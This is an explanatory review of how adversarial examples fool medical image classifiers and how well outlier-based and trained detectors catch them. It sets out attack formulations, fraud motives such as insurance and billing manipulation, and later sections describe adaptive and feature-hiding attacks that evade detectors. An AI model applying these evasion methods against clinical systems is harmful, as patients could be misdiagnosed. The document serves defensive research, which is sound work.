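# Detecting adversarial examples in biomedical models: the methods and why they remain weak

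## What adversarial inputs to biomedical classifiers are and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) shows a typical case. A neural network labels a chest X-ray healthy with 99.6% confidence, then labels it pneumonia with 99.9% confidence after the addition of a noise pattern too faint for a person to see. The caption calls the network a detector of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so one of the two disease names is presumably a mistake.

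Hospitals already use models to analyse chest images. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* evaluates a programme that NHS England launched in 2023 to fund such tools in 12 networks covering 66 NHS trusts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch adversarial examples before anyone acts on a model's output. A detector is a rule or a second model that gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold.

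The X-ray above is a typical case. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions and attacked all three. The X-ray model, which looked for pneumothorax, classified 94.9% of untouched images correctly and none of the attacked ones. A visible patch computed to mislead the model also left it with no correct answers, while a patch of similar size made from a real X-ray of the opposite class left it right 92.1% of the time. The harm therefore came from how the first patch was computed, rather than from its size.

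### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from the correct labels. An attacker runs the same machinery in the other direction, keeping the model fixed and changing the input so that the loss goes up. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write the problem as follows:

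maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, h the classifier, ℓ the loss and x′ the altered image. The constraint means that no single pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The common attacks share this aim and differ in how they search:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.
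- BIM, the basic iterative method, replaces the single step with many smaller ones.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes many small steps, but it starts from a random point within the budget and pulls the image back whenever a step carries it outside.
- CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, works on a different quantity: the gap between the model's raw score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class.

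Very small perturbations are enough to fool these classifiers. With ε at 1/255, a change of at most one step on a 256-level grey scale, the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier fell from 93.99% to 1.90% under FGSM and to zero under the other three attacks. Their skin-lesion classifier kept 29.98% accuracy under FGSM but fell below 0.5% under the other attacks.

Attackers can perturb clinical text and billing codes as well as images, though pixels are the most convenient target. In a hypothetical example from a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues replace "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" in a patient's notes. The new note is still accurate, but an algorithm's estimate of opioid risk drops from high to low. In another of their examples, a claim is approved once the clinic leaves out one accurate billing code. An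 "invisible" change to text or codes can't be defined as a small number added to each pixel, so it needs a different definition, which also complicates detection.

### Who would do this, and whether anyone has

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) is an early statement of the motives for such attacks, the first of which is money. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier agrees that the mole is malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could send in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, which is easier than adding adversarial noise. The insurer can respond by checking that the picture belongs to the right patient, because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, as Finlayson and colleagues argued in their 2018 paper. An adversarial example becomes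 useful once the insurer makes this check, because it is still a picture of the patient's own mole and so passes.

Companies as well as doctors could commit fraud. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment, and an insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery. The *Science* article also describes a more sympathetic attacker, a physician who words a record so that a prescribing algorithm will not refuse a patient in real need. Levy and colleagues add sabotage for revenge or political ends, and patients jumping the queue for treatment.

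The queue-jumping motive now looks weaker. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts. Patients did not get a lung cancer diagnosis significantly sooner when software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. A patient who tricked that system into raising a flag would probably have gained little.

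A saboteur must first break into the hospital's image archive, whereas the attacker in the fraud cases produces the image and needs no break-in. Levy and colleagues cite a long record of breaches to show that such break-ins are possible. But an intruder with that much access could use cruder methods, such as ransomware or wholly synthetic scans. Ransomware is the main threat in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), a report on new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments. On synthetic scans, The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that only 41% of radiologists who did not know a study's purpose spontaneously identified AI-generated X-rays. Those images are forgeries rather than adversarial examples, since nobody has perturbed a real scan to mislead a classifier, and a detector built for one threat may not work on the other.

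As of October 2026, there is no confirmed public record of an adversarial example being used against a deployed clinical model. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such attacks had not yet appeared in health care, although cruder gaming of billing algorithms was rampant. Recent literature still reports demonstrated vulnerabilities rather than real attacks. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) describe radiology systems as vulnerable to attacks that radiologists may be unable to see. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, also cites studies of susceptibility. *From model failure to system harm* separates adversarial findings from deployment evidence and warns against inferring injury to patients from a model's output alone. *No Evidence of Disease*, a 2026 paper, extends the laboratory work to models that write chest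 CT reports.

One contrary claim comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes six weeks of adversarial tampering with chest X-rays at an NHS trust. It names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no confirmation from a regulator, the NHS or the press has surfaced, so it does not count as evidence here. The lack of other reports is not very reassuring, because organisations publish few AI security incidents of any kind and a successful attack leaves an image that looks normal.

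### What the attacker knows

How well a detector performs depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and three situations matter.

An attacker may have white-box access to the classifier, meaning access to its internal parameters, and either not know or not care that a detector is also in use. A standard attack tries only to fool the classifier. FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW, used as described above, are all standard attacks.

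An attacker may know both the classifier and the detector. The attacker then looks for an x′ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores below its threshold. This is called an adaptive attack. It is harder than a standard attack because some inputs that fool the classifier will set off the detector. The main thing to find out about any detector is how much harder it makes the attack, and a test that uses only standard attacks can't measure that.

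A black-box attacker, who knows neither, can train a substitute model and build adversarial examples on it in the hope that they also work on the real one. Such a transfer attack is not guaranteed to work, as Levy and colleagues note, but it often does. When Finlayson and colleagues built their attacks on an independently trained copy, the X-ray classifier was right 15.1% of the time, the skin classifier 37.9% and the retinal classifier 0.01%. Their copies had the same architecture as the targets, which favors the attacker, though perhaps only slightly in medicine, where most published classifiers at the time were built on a few standard networks.

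One practical reason to take a fully informed attacker seriously is that clinical AI systems are commercial products, so an attacker can buy a copy and extract the model from it, as Levy and colleagues point out. Yet they found that the medical imaging defences proposed by 2022 all assumed an attacker who would not take the defence into account. Tests against standard attacks have some value, since a fraudster with off-the-shelf software is a plausible opponent, but they only show how a detector performs until that fraudster learns it exists.

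### How to score a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of normal images and attacked versions of images that the classifier had got right. At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Because the two rates change with the threshold, papers tend to report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) explains why radiology researchers prefer AUC to accuracy, which misleads when one class is rare.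 For example, Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier had an accuracy of 93.99% before any attack but an AUC of only 61.25%, presumably because most scans were normal and the classifier labelled most scans normal.

AUC can also mislead, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would choose. A department that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of its normal scans cares about only the leftmost hundredth of the curve. A detector could catch nothing there and lose only one percentage point of AUC.

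In a hypothetical test, a detector scores 1,000 normal images and 100 adversarial ones. Fifty of the normal images are unusual for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a pacemaker or poor exposure, and get high scores.

| Detector's score | Normal images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 80 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 950 | 0 |

Pairing each of the 100 adversarial images with each of the 1,000 normal images gives 100,000 pairs. The 20 top-scoring adversarial images outscore all 1,000 normal images and the other 80 outscore 950 each, so the adversarial image scores higher in 96,000 pairs, an AUC of 96%. If the detector may flag no more than 1% of normal images, or ten, its threshold has to sit among the scores of the 50 unusual normal scans, above the other 80 adversarial images. It then catches only the top 20 adversarial images,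 a true-positive rate of 20%. Catching the other 80 would mean flagging all 50 unusual scans too, a false-positive rate of 5%.

The problem also arises with ordinary score distributions. If the scores of normal and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 95% corresponds to a true-positive rate of 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. An AUC of 98%, which Ma and colleagues reported for simple detectors against standard attacks, would correspond to about 72%. Whether a 1% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are in a working hospital.

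### Rejecting, repairing and resisting

Detection is one of three broad defences, and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own objective.

A detector learns to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for normal ones. It doesn't change the classifier or recover the right diagnosis, so someone has to repeat the rejected scan or read it without the model.

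Purification processes every input before classification to try to remove the adversarial change. The classifier should then be correct on both cleaned adversarial images and normal images that have gone through the same cleaning. The second requirement is hard to meet in medicine. Dong and colleagues note that the diagnostic region of a medical image may occupy only a few pixels, so a purifier can remove the lesion along with the noise.

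Robust training changes the classifier itself. In its usual form, adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they have tried within the budget. Robust training often lowers accuracy on ordinary patients. Finlayson and colleagues regarded this as an ethical problem as much as a technical one, because developers must decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for protection against a hypothetical attacker.

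In robust training, the developer minimises the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, and the search for that perturbation starts again each time the model changes. Dong and colleagues' objectives for purification and detection instead take the perturbation as given. A detector trained this way has to recognise the attacks it was shown, but nothing in the objective requires it to recognise an attack designed to evade it.

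## Outlier tests and trained detectors that read the classifier's features

A detector can avoid depending on known attacks if its developer models only normal images and flags whatever doesn't fit. Pixels are a poor basis for this, because an adversarial X-ray may differ from the clean original by only about one grey level at each point, far less than the X-rays of two healthy patients differ from each other. Many detectors for medical images therefore use the classifier's features, the numbers that a neural network computes in its inner layers to make a prediction. An attack has to change some of these numbers to change the prediction.

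### From an image to an alarm

Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, built a simple detector of this kind for DenseNet-121, a standard image network that they had trained to find 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean training images through the classifier and record the 1,024 features that it computes for each one just before its output.
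2. Fit a statistical model to these features, in this case their average and their spread.
3. Compute the features of each new image in the same way and work out how unlikely they are under the model.
4. Reject the image if it is too unlikely. Li and Zhu set the threshold so that 95% of the clean training images would pass.

No attack appears anywhere in the procedure. An image that passes goes on to the output layer for its diagnosis.

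The threshold should produce false alarms on 5% of clean images if new clean images score like the training images. They may not, because a model fits the data used to build it somewhat better than new data, and the gap grows when there are many features and few images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an extreme case with natural photographs, where a detector whose threshold was set on its own fitting data flagged 77% of clean images. The remedy is to set the threshold on clean images that were not used for fitting. The problem was probably smaller for Li and Zhu, who had nearly 80,000 training images.

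### Five outlier scores

Five forms of the model in step 2 recur in this literature. In the formulas, z(x) stands for the features of an input x.

Kernel density measures how crowded an input's neighbourhood is. Ma and colleagues compare the input with the training images of the class that the classifier has assigned to it:

KD(x) = (1/|Xₖ|) Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²), summed over all x′ in Xₖ

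Xₖ is the set of training images in that class, and |Xₖ| is the number of images in it. Each term shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the two images move apart, and the bandwidth σ controls how fast. If σ is 1 and the class has only two training images, an input at distances 1 and 2 from them has a density of 0.19, while an input at distances 3 and 4 has a density of 0.00006. A low density is suspicious because, if an attacker has pushed a healthy X-ray into the pneumonia class, its features may lie in a sparse region, some way from those of real pneumonia patients.

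Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, depends on how the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in a space of d dimensions by 2 to the power d. The distances to the neighbours therefore give an estimate of d:

LID(x) = −[ (1/n) Σ log( rᵢ(x) / rₙ(x) ) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1 to n

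Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of n neighbours. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7, and distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5. A high value means that the neighbours are all at similar distances, as they tend to be for a point off to one side of the data. The method relies on adversarial examples lying in such places. Ma and colleagues compute LID at every layer of the network, so each image gets a list of scores.

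Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the clean data, in units of the data's own spread:

D²(x) = (z(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μ)

The vector μ is the average of the clean features. C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

If two features have mean (0, 0), variances 1 and 4, and no correlation, an image with features (3, 2) has a squared distance of 3²/1 + 2²/4 = 10. If the clean features follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95% of clean images score below 5.99, so the detector flags this image. An image at (0, 4) has a larger straight-line distance from the centre (4 against 3.6), but it passes with a squared distance of 4²/4 = 4 because the second feature normally varies more. If the two features had a correlation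 of 0.8, the image at (3, 2) would score 14.4, since a value of 3 on the first feature would normally come with about 4.8 on the second.

Lee and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2018, which uses a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them. As *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it, the detector computes the distance to every class mean and uses the smallest as its score, so an image is suspicious only if it is far from every class.

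Li and Zhu ignore the classes and fit a single multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 1,024 dimensions, to all the clean features together. The score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the new image, and low values are suspicious:

log p(z) = −½ [ 2 Σ log Rᵢᵢ + ‖R⁻¹(z − μ)‖² + d log 2π ]

R is a triangular matrix chosen so that RRᵀ = C, and d is the number of features. Li and Zhu use logarithms because the raw height is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero, and they add a small constant to the diagonal of C to stabilise the calculation. Only the middle term depends on the new image, and it is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The single Gaussian therefore ranks images in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance from one overall mean. One mean arguably suits chest X-rays, since a patient can have several of the 14 conditions at once rather than belonging to a single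 class.

Bayesian uncertainty depends on how stable the prediction is, and not on where the features lie. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each pass of the same image goes through a slightly different network and gives a slightly different answer. With T passes and outputs p₁ to p_T, the variance of the answers is:

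U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ pₜ‖²

U is close to zero if the probability of a tumour stays between 0.96 and 0.98 on every pass, and large if it varies between 0.3 and 0.95. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the technique to brain MRI with 20 passes per image.

Dropout may help detect an adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the network changes the answer. But an attacker can push the image well past the boundary, and the answers may then agree again. Recent medical work on dropout is about ordinary mistakes rather than errors found by someone searching for the model's weak spots. For example, *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique flags confident but error-prone predictions by a chest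 X-ray classifier trained on 137,593 images, which is useful in a clinic.

### Results without any attacks in training

Li and Zhu tested their Gaussian on 1,000 clean X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public archive of 112,120 images, and on attacked versions of the same images. They generated the attacks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, a variant of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. Against white-box attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.02, the detector scored 0.936 for FGSM and 0.975 for each of the other three. It beat two general-purpose outlier methods, isolation forests and one-class support vector machines, in every test.

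Li and Zhu call these numbers F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged images that are attacks. They look more like accuracies. The table gives 0.5 for a system with no detector, which is the accuracy of accepting every image when half are adversarial. If they are accuracies, 0.975 is exactly the score of a detector that catches all 1,000 attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of the clean images, as the threshold allows. The FGSM score would mean that the detector caught about 92% of the attacks.

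The 5% of scans that the detector wrongly rejected were probably not a random sample of patients. The classifier had an AUC of 82.0% for diagnosis on the images the detector accepted, slightly above its 81.7% on clean images with no detector. Li and Zhu suggest that the wrongly rejected scans were unusual ones that the classifier also diagnosed poorly.

For a black-box test, they built the attacks on a different network, ResNet-50, with a larger budget of 0.05. The score against PGD fell to 0.903, or about 86% of attacks caught on the same reading, while the score against FGSM rose to 0.958. They say the PGD score fell because attacks with many steps keep increasing the disturbance in the features of the network they were built on, and much less of that disturbance carries over to another network. The larger budget may have made FGSM easier to catch. The transferred attacks also did less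 harm. On the mixture of clean and PGD images, the undefended classifier had an AUC of 74.1%, compared with 61.6% when the attacker had white-box access.

Mohandas and Manwani (2023), in *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, repeated the experiment with the same four attacks. The plain Gaussian did worse this time, scoring 88.5 out of 100 against FGSM and about 92 against the others. They reported a score of 100 against every attack when they normalised and standardised the features before fitting the Gaussian.

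This improvement is hard to explain. Multiplying a feature by a fixed number doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix rescales with the feature. The gain would have to come from the small constant added to the matrix's diagonal or from a different kind of normalisation, and the paper gives no formula for the normalisation step. A perfect score is also inconsistent with the stated threshold, which should reject 5% of clean images. Until somebody reproduces the result, it is safer to rely on the lower scores.

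An outlier test also can't distinguish an attack from anything else that makes an image unusual. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) found that genuine JPEG-compressed images had larger Mahalanobis distances than adversarial ones. The AUC was close to zero, so the test almost always rated the compressed images as more suspicious than the adversarial ones. Combining distances from five layers looked promising in a pilot with 100 images per category, but the study abandoned outlier tests on features after a larger evaluation. The study was about deepfakes, and medical images may behave differently. Li and Zhu's experiment could not show whether they do, because its clean test images came from the same archive as its training images.

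### Detectors trained on labelled attacks

A developer who has adversarial examples can treat detection as an ordinary classification problem. Dong and colleagues write the objective as follows:

minimise E[ L(f(x + δ), 1) + β L(f(x), 0) ]

Here f is the detector, x a clean image, δ the adversarial change and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Raising β increases the penalty for false alarms relative to missed attacks. The developer no longer needs a statistical model of normal features, but does need existing attacks to supply δ. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) argue in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* that the scarcity of labelled medical images limits how well a defence generalises, and they too prefer a detector that needs no examples of attacks.

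In practice many detectors combine the two approaches. Ma and colleagues computed kernel density and LID as described above, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the scores of labelled clean and adversarial images instead of just setting a threshold. They trained two more detectors directly on the 128 features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The other was a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two groups; its input features were rounded to a few levels.

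For each type of image, they trained the detectors on about four-fifths of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. The table gives each detector's AUC against FGSM, followed by its lowest AUC across BIM, PGD and CW.

| Detector | Retina: FGSM | Retina: lowest of others | Chest X-ray: FGSM | Chest X-ray: lowest of others | Skin: FGSM | Skin: lowest of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
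| Kernel density | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| LID | 94.20 | 99.20 | 78.40 | 95.20 | 64.83 | 92.72 |
| Raw features | 99.97 | 99.99 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 98.65 | 99.48 |
| Rounded features | 98.87 | 99.82 | 87.63 | 92.07 | 86.53 | 89.27 |

Of the 48 combinations of detector, attack and image type, 32 have an AUC above 98%. The same methods often score below 80% on natural photographs against FGSM and BIM. Ma and colleagues attribute this gap to medical perturbations disturbing regions far outside the lesion. But the exceptions are large. LID did little better than guessing against FGSM on skin images, although FGSM is the crudest of the four attacks. Li and Zhu's Gaussian detector was also weakest against FGSM when the attacker had white-box access, which fits their view that attacks with more steps disturb the features more.

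The evaluation set for the skin results had only 107 images, so a single false alarm would mean a false-positive rate of about 1%. That is too few images to measure how a detector behaves at the low false-positive rates a hospital would want.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one attack would recognise the others. They trained detectors on either FGSM or PGD and tested them on the remaining three attacks, and the AUC was 100% every time. (They report using the rounded features in the text, but the raw ones in the table's caption.) They conclude that detectors transfer well to unforeseen attacks.

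The design does not support such a strong conclusion. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on the same underlying images, so a detector trained on a patient's scan and its FGSM version was then tested on the PGD version of the same scan. A detector in a hospital would face a new attack on a new patient's scan. The four attacks are also similar, since they all follow the gradient of a loss, and CW was run with the same stepping procedure as PGD.

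### Cancer images and the size of the perturbation

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared detectors on cancer images. They kept the training and test images separate and varied the perturbation budget, which most earlier medical studies had held fixed. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a lesion was malignant, one each for lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. All three used VGG16, an older standard network.

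They then trained five detectors on BIM attacks and tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM. Two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, worked directly from the image. The other three, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, used features extracted by a DenseNet-121. So none of the five used the features of the VGG16 classifier under attack.

The table shows the percentage of images that each detector labelled correctly when the attack was BIM. Half of the test images were clean and half adversarial, so guessing would give 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.004 is about one grey level.

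| Detector | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6 | 92.3 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 95.3 |
| Support vector machine | 86.9 | 91.4 | 68.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| Random forest | 81.2 | 89.1 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 97.9 |

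The detectors also worked against PGD, an attack they had not trained on. Against PGD at 0.004, ResNet-50 was right on all the CT scans and mammograms and on 90.0% of the MRI scans, matching or exceeding its results against BIM. But no detector was best in every case. Against FGSM at 0.004 on MRI, ResNet-50 was right on 73.3% of the scans, while the random forest, the weakest detector on the other two types of image, reached 96.5%.

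Accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are missed adversarial images or false alarms. On MRI, the support vector machine scored the same 84.1% in four of its six tests, regardless of the attack. The most likely reason is that it caught every adversarial image in those tests and all its errors were false alarms. If so, it rejected about 32% of the clean scans.

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Joel and colleagues improved detection by training on smaller perturbations, but only up to a point, because clean and adversarial images eventually became too similar for the detector to learn the difference. They consider this limitation tolerable because a perturbation too small to detect is also less likely to change the diagnosis.

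Their own MRI results make that hard to accept. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.004 cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.65%, yet the DenseNet-121 detector labelled only 80.5% of the images correctly. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, PGD with a budget of 0.3/255, less than a third as large, cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0.56%. The smallest harmful perturbation depends on the classifier, so a detector that is adequate for one model may miss harmful perturbations when used with another.

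Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training, using BIM at 0.004 and an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The classifier's accuracy with the ResNet-50 detector in front of it was 75.6% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 74.1% on MRI. Adversarial training gave 75.8%, 66.6% and 87.9%, and the two together gave 77.6%, 70.4% and 80.0%. The comparison somewhat favours detection, because attacked images that the detector caught were not counted, whereas the adversarially trained classifier still had to classify them. Even so, detection was clearly better only on mammograms, and combining the two methods beat each alone only on CT.

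### Studies since 2025

These scores are still used, mostly as baselines for newer methods. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its detector with LID and Mahalanobis distance on natural images, using attacks that include FGSM and BIM. In medicine, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a detector that adds noise to the input with Mahalanobis distance. They used chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, and tested FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

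They report that Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than their own method on every classifier and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures for it. The comparison was also uneven because they computed the distance from three layers for two networks but, to save computation, from only one layer for the third, a vision transformer.

All four of their attacks are standard, as are those used by Ma, Li and Zhu, Mohandas and Manwani, and Joel. Attackers can also target the features directly. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) adds a term to existing attacks that keeps a medical image's features close to those of clean images. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a small penalty of a similar kind cut Mahalanobis detection on natural images from 100% to zero.

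## Why standard attacks on medical images are easy to spot, and how others pass

Detectors that read a classifier's features catch standard attacks more reliably on medical images than on photographs. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) concluded that this is because the features of medical classifiers are unusually easy to change. A standard attack changes them so much that the image becomes an outlier, but an attacker can use the same weakness to keep them within normal values and avoid detection. The group's 2023 paper, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, extended the work to classifiers with more than two classes and a set of brain CT scans.

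### Why a standard attack produces outliers

The last layer of a classifier turns the features into a raw score for each class. Feature zᵢ counts towards the score of class k with a weight wᵢₖ:

lₖ = Σ wᵢₖ zᵢ, summed over all features i

(This omits a constant for each class, which doesn't affect the result.) A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, these are p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1.

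Suppose class 0 is healthy and class 1 is pneumonia, and an attacker wants a healthy X-ray to come out as pneumonia. The attacker lowers the loss for the pneumonia label, J = −log p₁. (With two classes, raising the loss for the healthy label pushes the features in the same direction.) Yao and colleagues work out how J responds to a small change in feature i:

1. J changes at a rate of p₀ with the healthy score and p₁ − 1 with the pneumonia score.
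2. The feature affects both scores through its weights, so J changes with the feature at a rate of p₀wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1)wᵢ₁.
3. Since p₀ = 1 − p₁, this rate equals (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁).

The weights don't change during an attack, and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the gradient gets smaller as the attack succeeds but never changes direction. Every step pushes up the features with a larger weight for pneumonia than for healthy and pushes down those with a smaller one.

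In a made-up example with two features, the pneumonia weights exceed the healthy weights by 3 and 2, and the classifier predicts "pneumonia" when 3z₁ + 2z₂ is above 4. At (0, 0), the probability of pneumonia is 0.018 and the gradient is (−2.95, −1.96). At (3, 2), the probability is 0.9999 and the gradient is (−0.00037, −0.00025). The second gradient is thousands of times smaller, but its components are still in a ratio of 3 to 2.

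BIM and PGD move each pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction helps the attack, regardless of the size of the gradient. The steps therefore stay the same size even after the classifier's output is nearly certain. In the example, the diagnosis changes at about (0.9, 0.6), but an attack that continues to (3, 2) reaches a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10 in the two-feature detector described earlier, well above the detector's threshold of 5.99.

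The theorem covers only the gradient at the features, but an attacker changes pixels, and the layers in between can alter the direction in which the features move. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how the features moved. The changes resembled the differences between the weights and were similar from one step to the next and from one attack to another.

A constant direction doesn't by itself make an attacked image an outlier, because real pneumonia patients also lie in that direction. The attack must also go too far, or combine features in a way that real disease doesn't. The CW results suggest that going too far only partly explains why attacks are detected. In the extended paper, the CW attack aimed for the desired class to lead the next one by the average margin in the dataset, so it should have gained little by pushing the classifier to extreme confidence. The Mahalanobis detector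 still had an AUC of 99.8% on retinal images and 100% on chest X-rays, presumably because the attack reached an ordinary level of confidence through an unusual combination of features.

With more than two classes, the gradient for a target class c becomes:

∂J/∂zᵢ = Σ pₖ(wᵢₖ − wᵢ꜀), summed over all classes k other than c

The probabilities pₖ change during the attack, so the direction in which it pushes a feature can change too. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 for the target class, 0 for class a and 2 for class b. The gradient is then p_b − p_a, and its sign depends on which of those two classes is more probable at the time. The sign is certain to stay negative only if the feature's weight for the target class is at least as large as its weight for every other class. The attack pushes these features up throughout, and they can still make it detectable. Yao's group confirmed the pattern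 on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

The theorem may explain some of the gap between medical images and photographs, since many medical tests use two classes and photograph benchmarks use ten or more. It can't explain much, because detectors also scored 100% on the brain scans, which had four classes.

### Why medical features move further

Yao and colleagues compared the two kinds of image directly in a stress test. Their attack tried to raise or lower the average feature value in a chosen layer as much as possible, a simpler aim than the usual one of causing a wrong diagnosis. They used BIM with a budget of 1/256 on a ResNet-50, once with retinal images and once with CIFAR-10. The table gives the average feature values before and after the attack that raised them.

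| Layer | Retinal images: before | Retinal images: after | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 45 | 0.191 | 0.731 | 0.166 | 0.203 |
| 48 | 0.375 | 2.048 | 0.190 | 0.264 |

In layer 48, the average rose more than fivefold for retinal images and by 39% for photographs. When the attack pushed the features down, the average fell by 74% for retinal images and 22% for photographs. The gap is much wider in layer 48 than in layer 36, so the disturbance seems to grow as it passes through the network.

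CIFAR-10 is an uneven comparison, because its photographs are only 32 pixels across and the group's medical images are 256. With the same limit on each pixel, an attacker can change 64 times as many pixels in the medical image. The group's other results suggest that this matters, since CT volumes were easier to attack than two-dimensional images, and halving the volumes' resolution in each dimension made the classifier considerably more robust. But in the extended paper, the group repeated the stress test with chest X-rays and ImageNet, whose photographs researchers normally use at about the size of a medical image, and found that the medical features still moved more. Image size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

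Ma and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the perturbation spreading outside the lesion. They compared heat maps of the regions that most influenced the classifier's output before and after an attack. In a photograph of a cat, the most influential region stayed on the cat, moving from its ear to its face. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They also found that a medical image activates only a small, simple region of the network's inner layers, so a distortion elsewhere stands out. They predicted that an attack using the diseased region might produce features that no detector could distinguish from normal ones.

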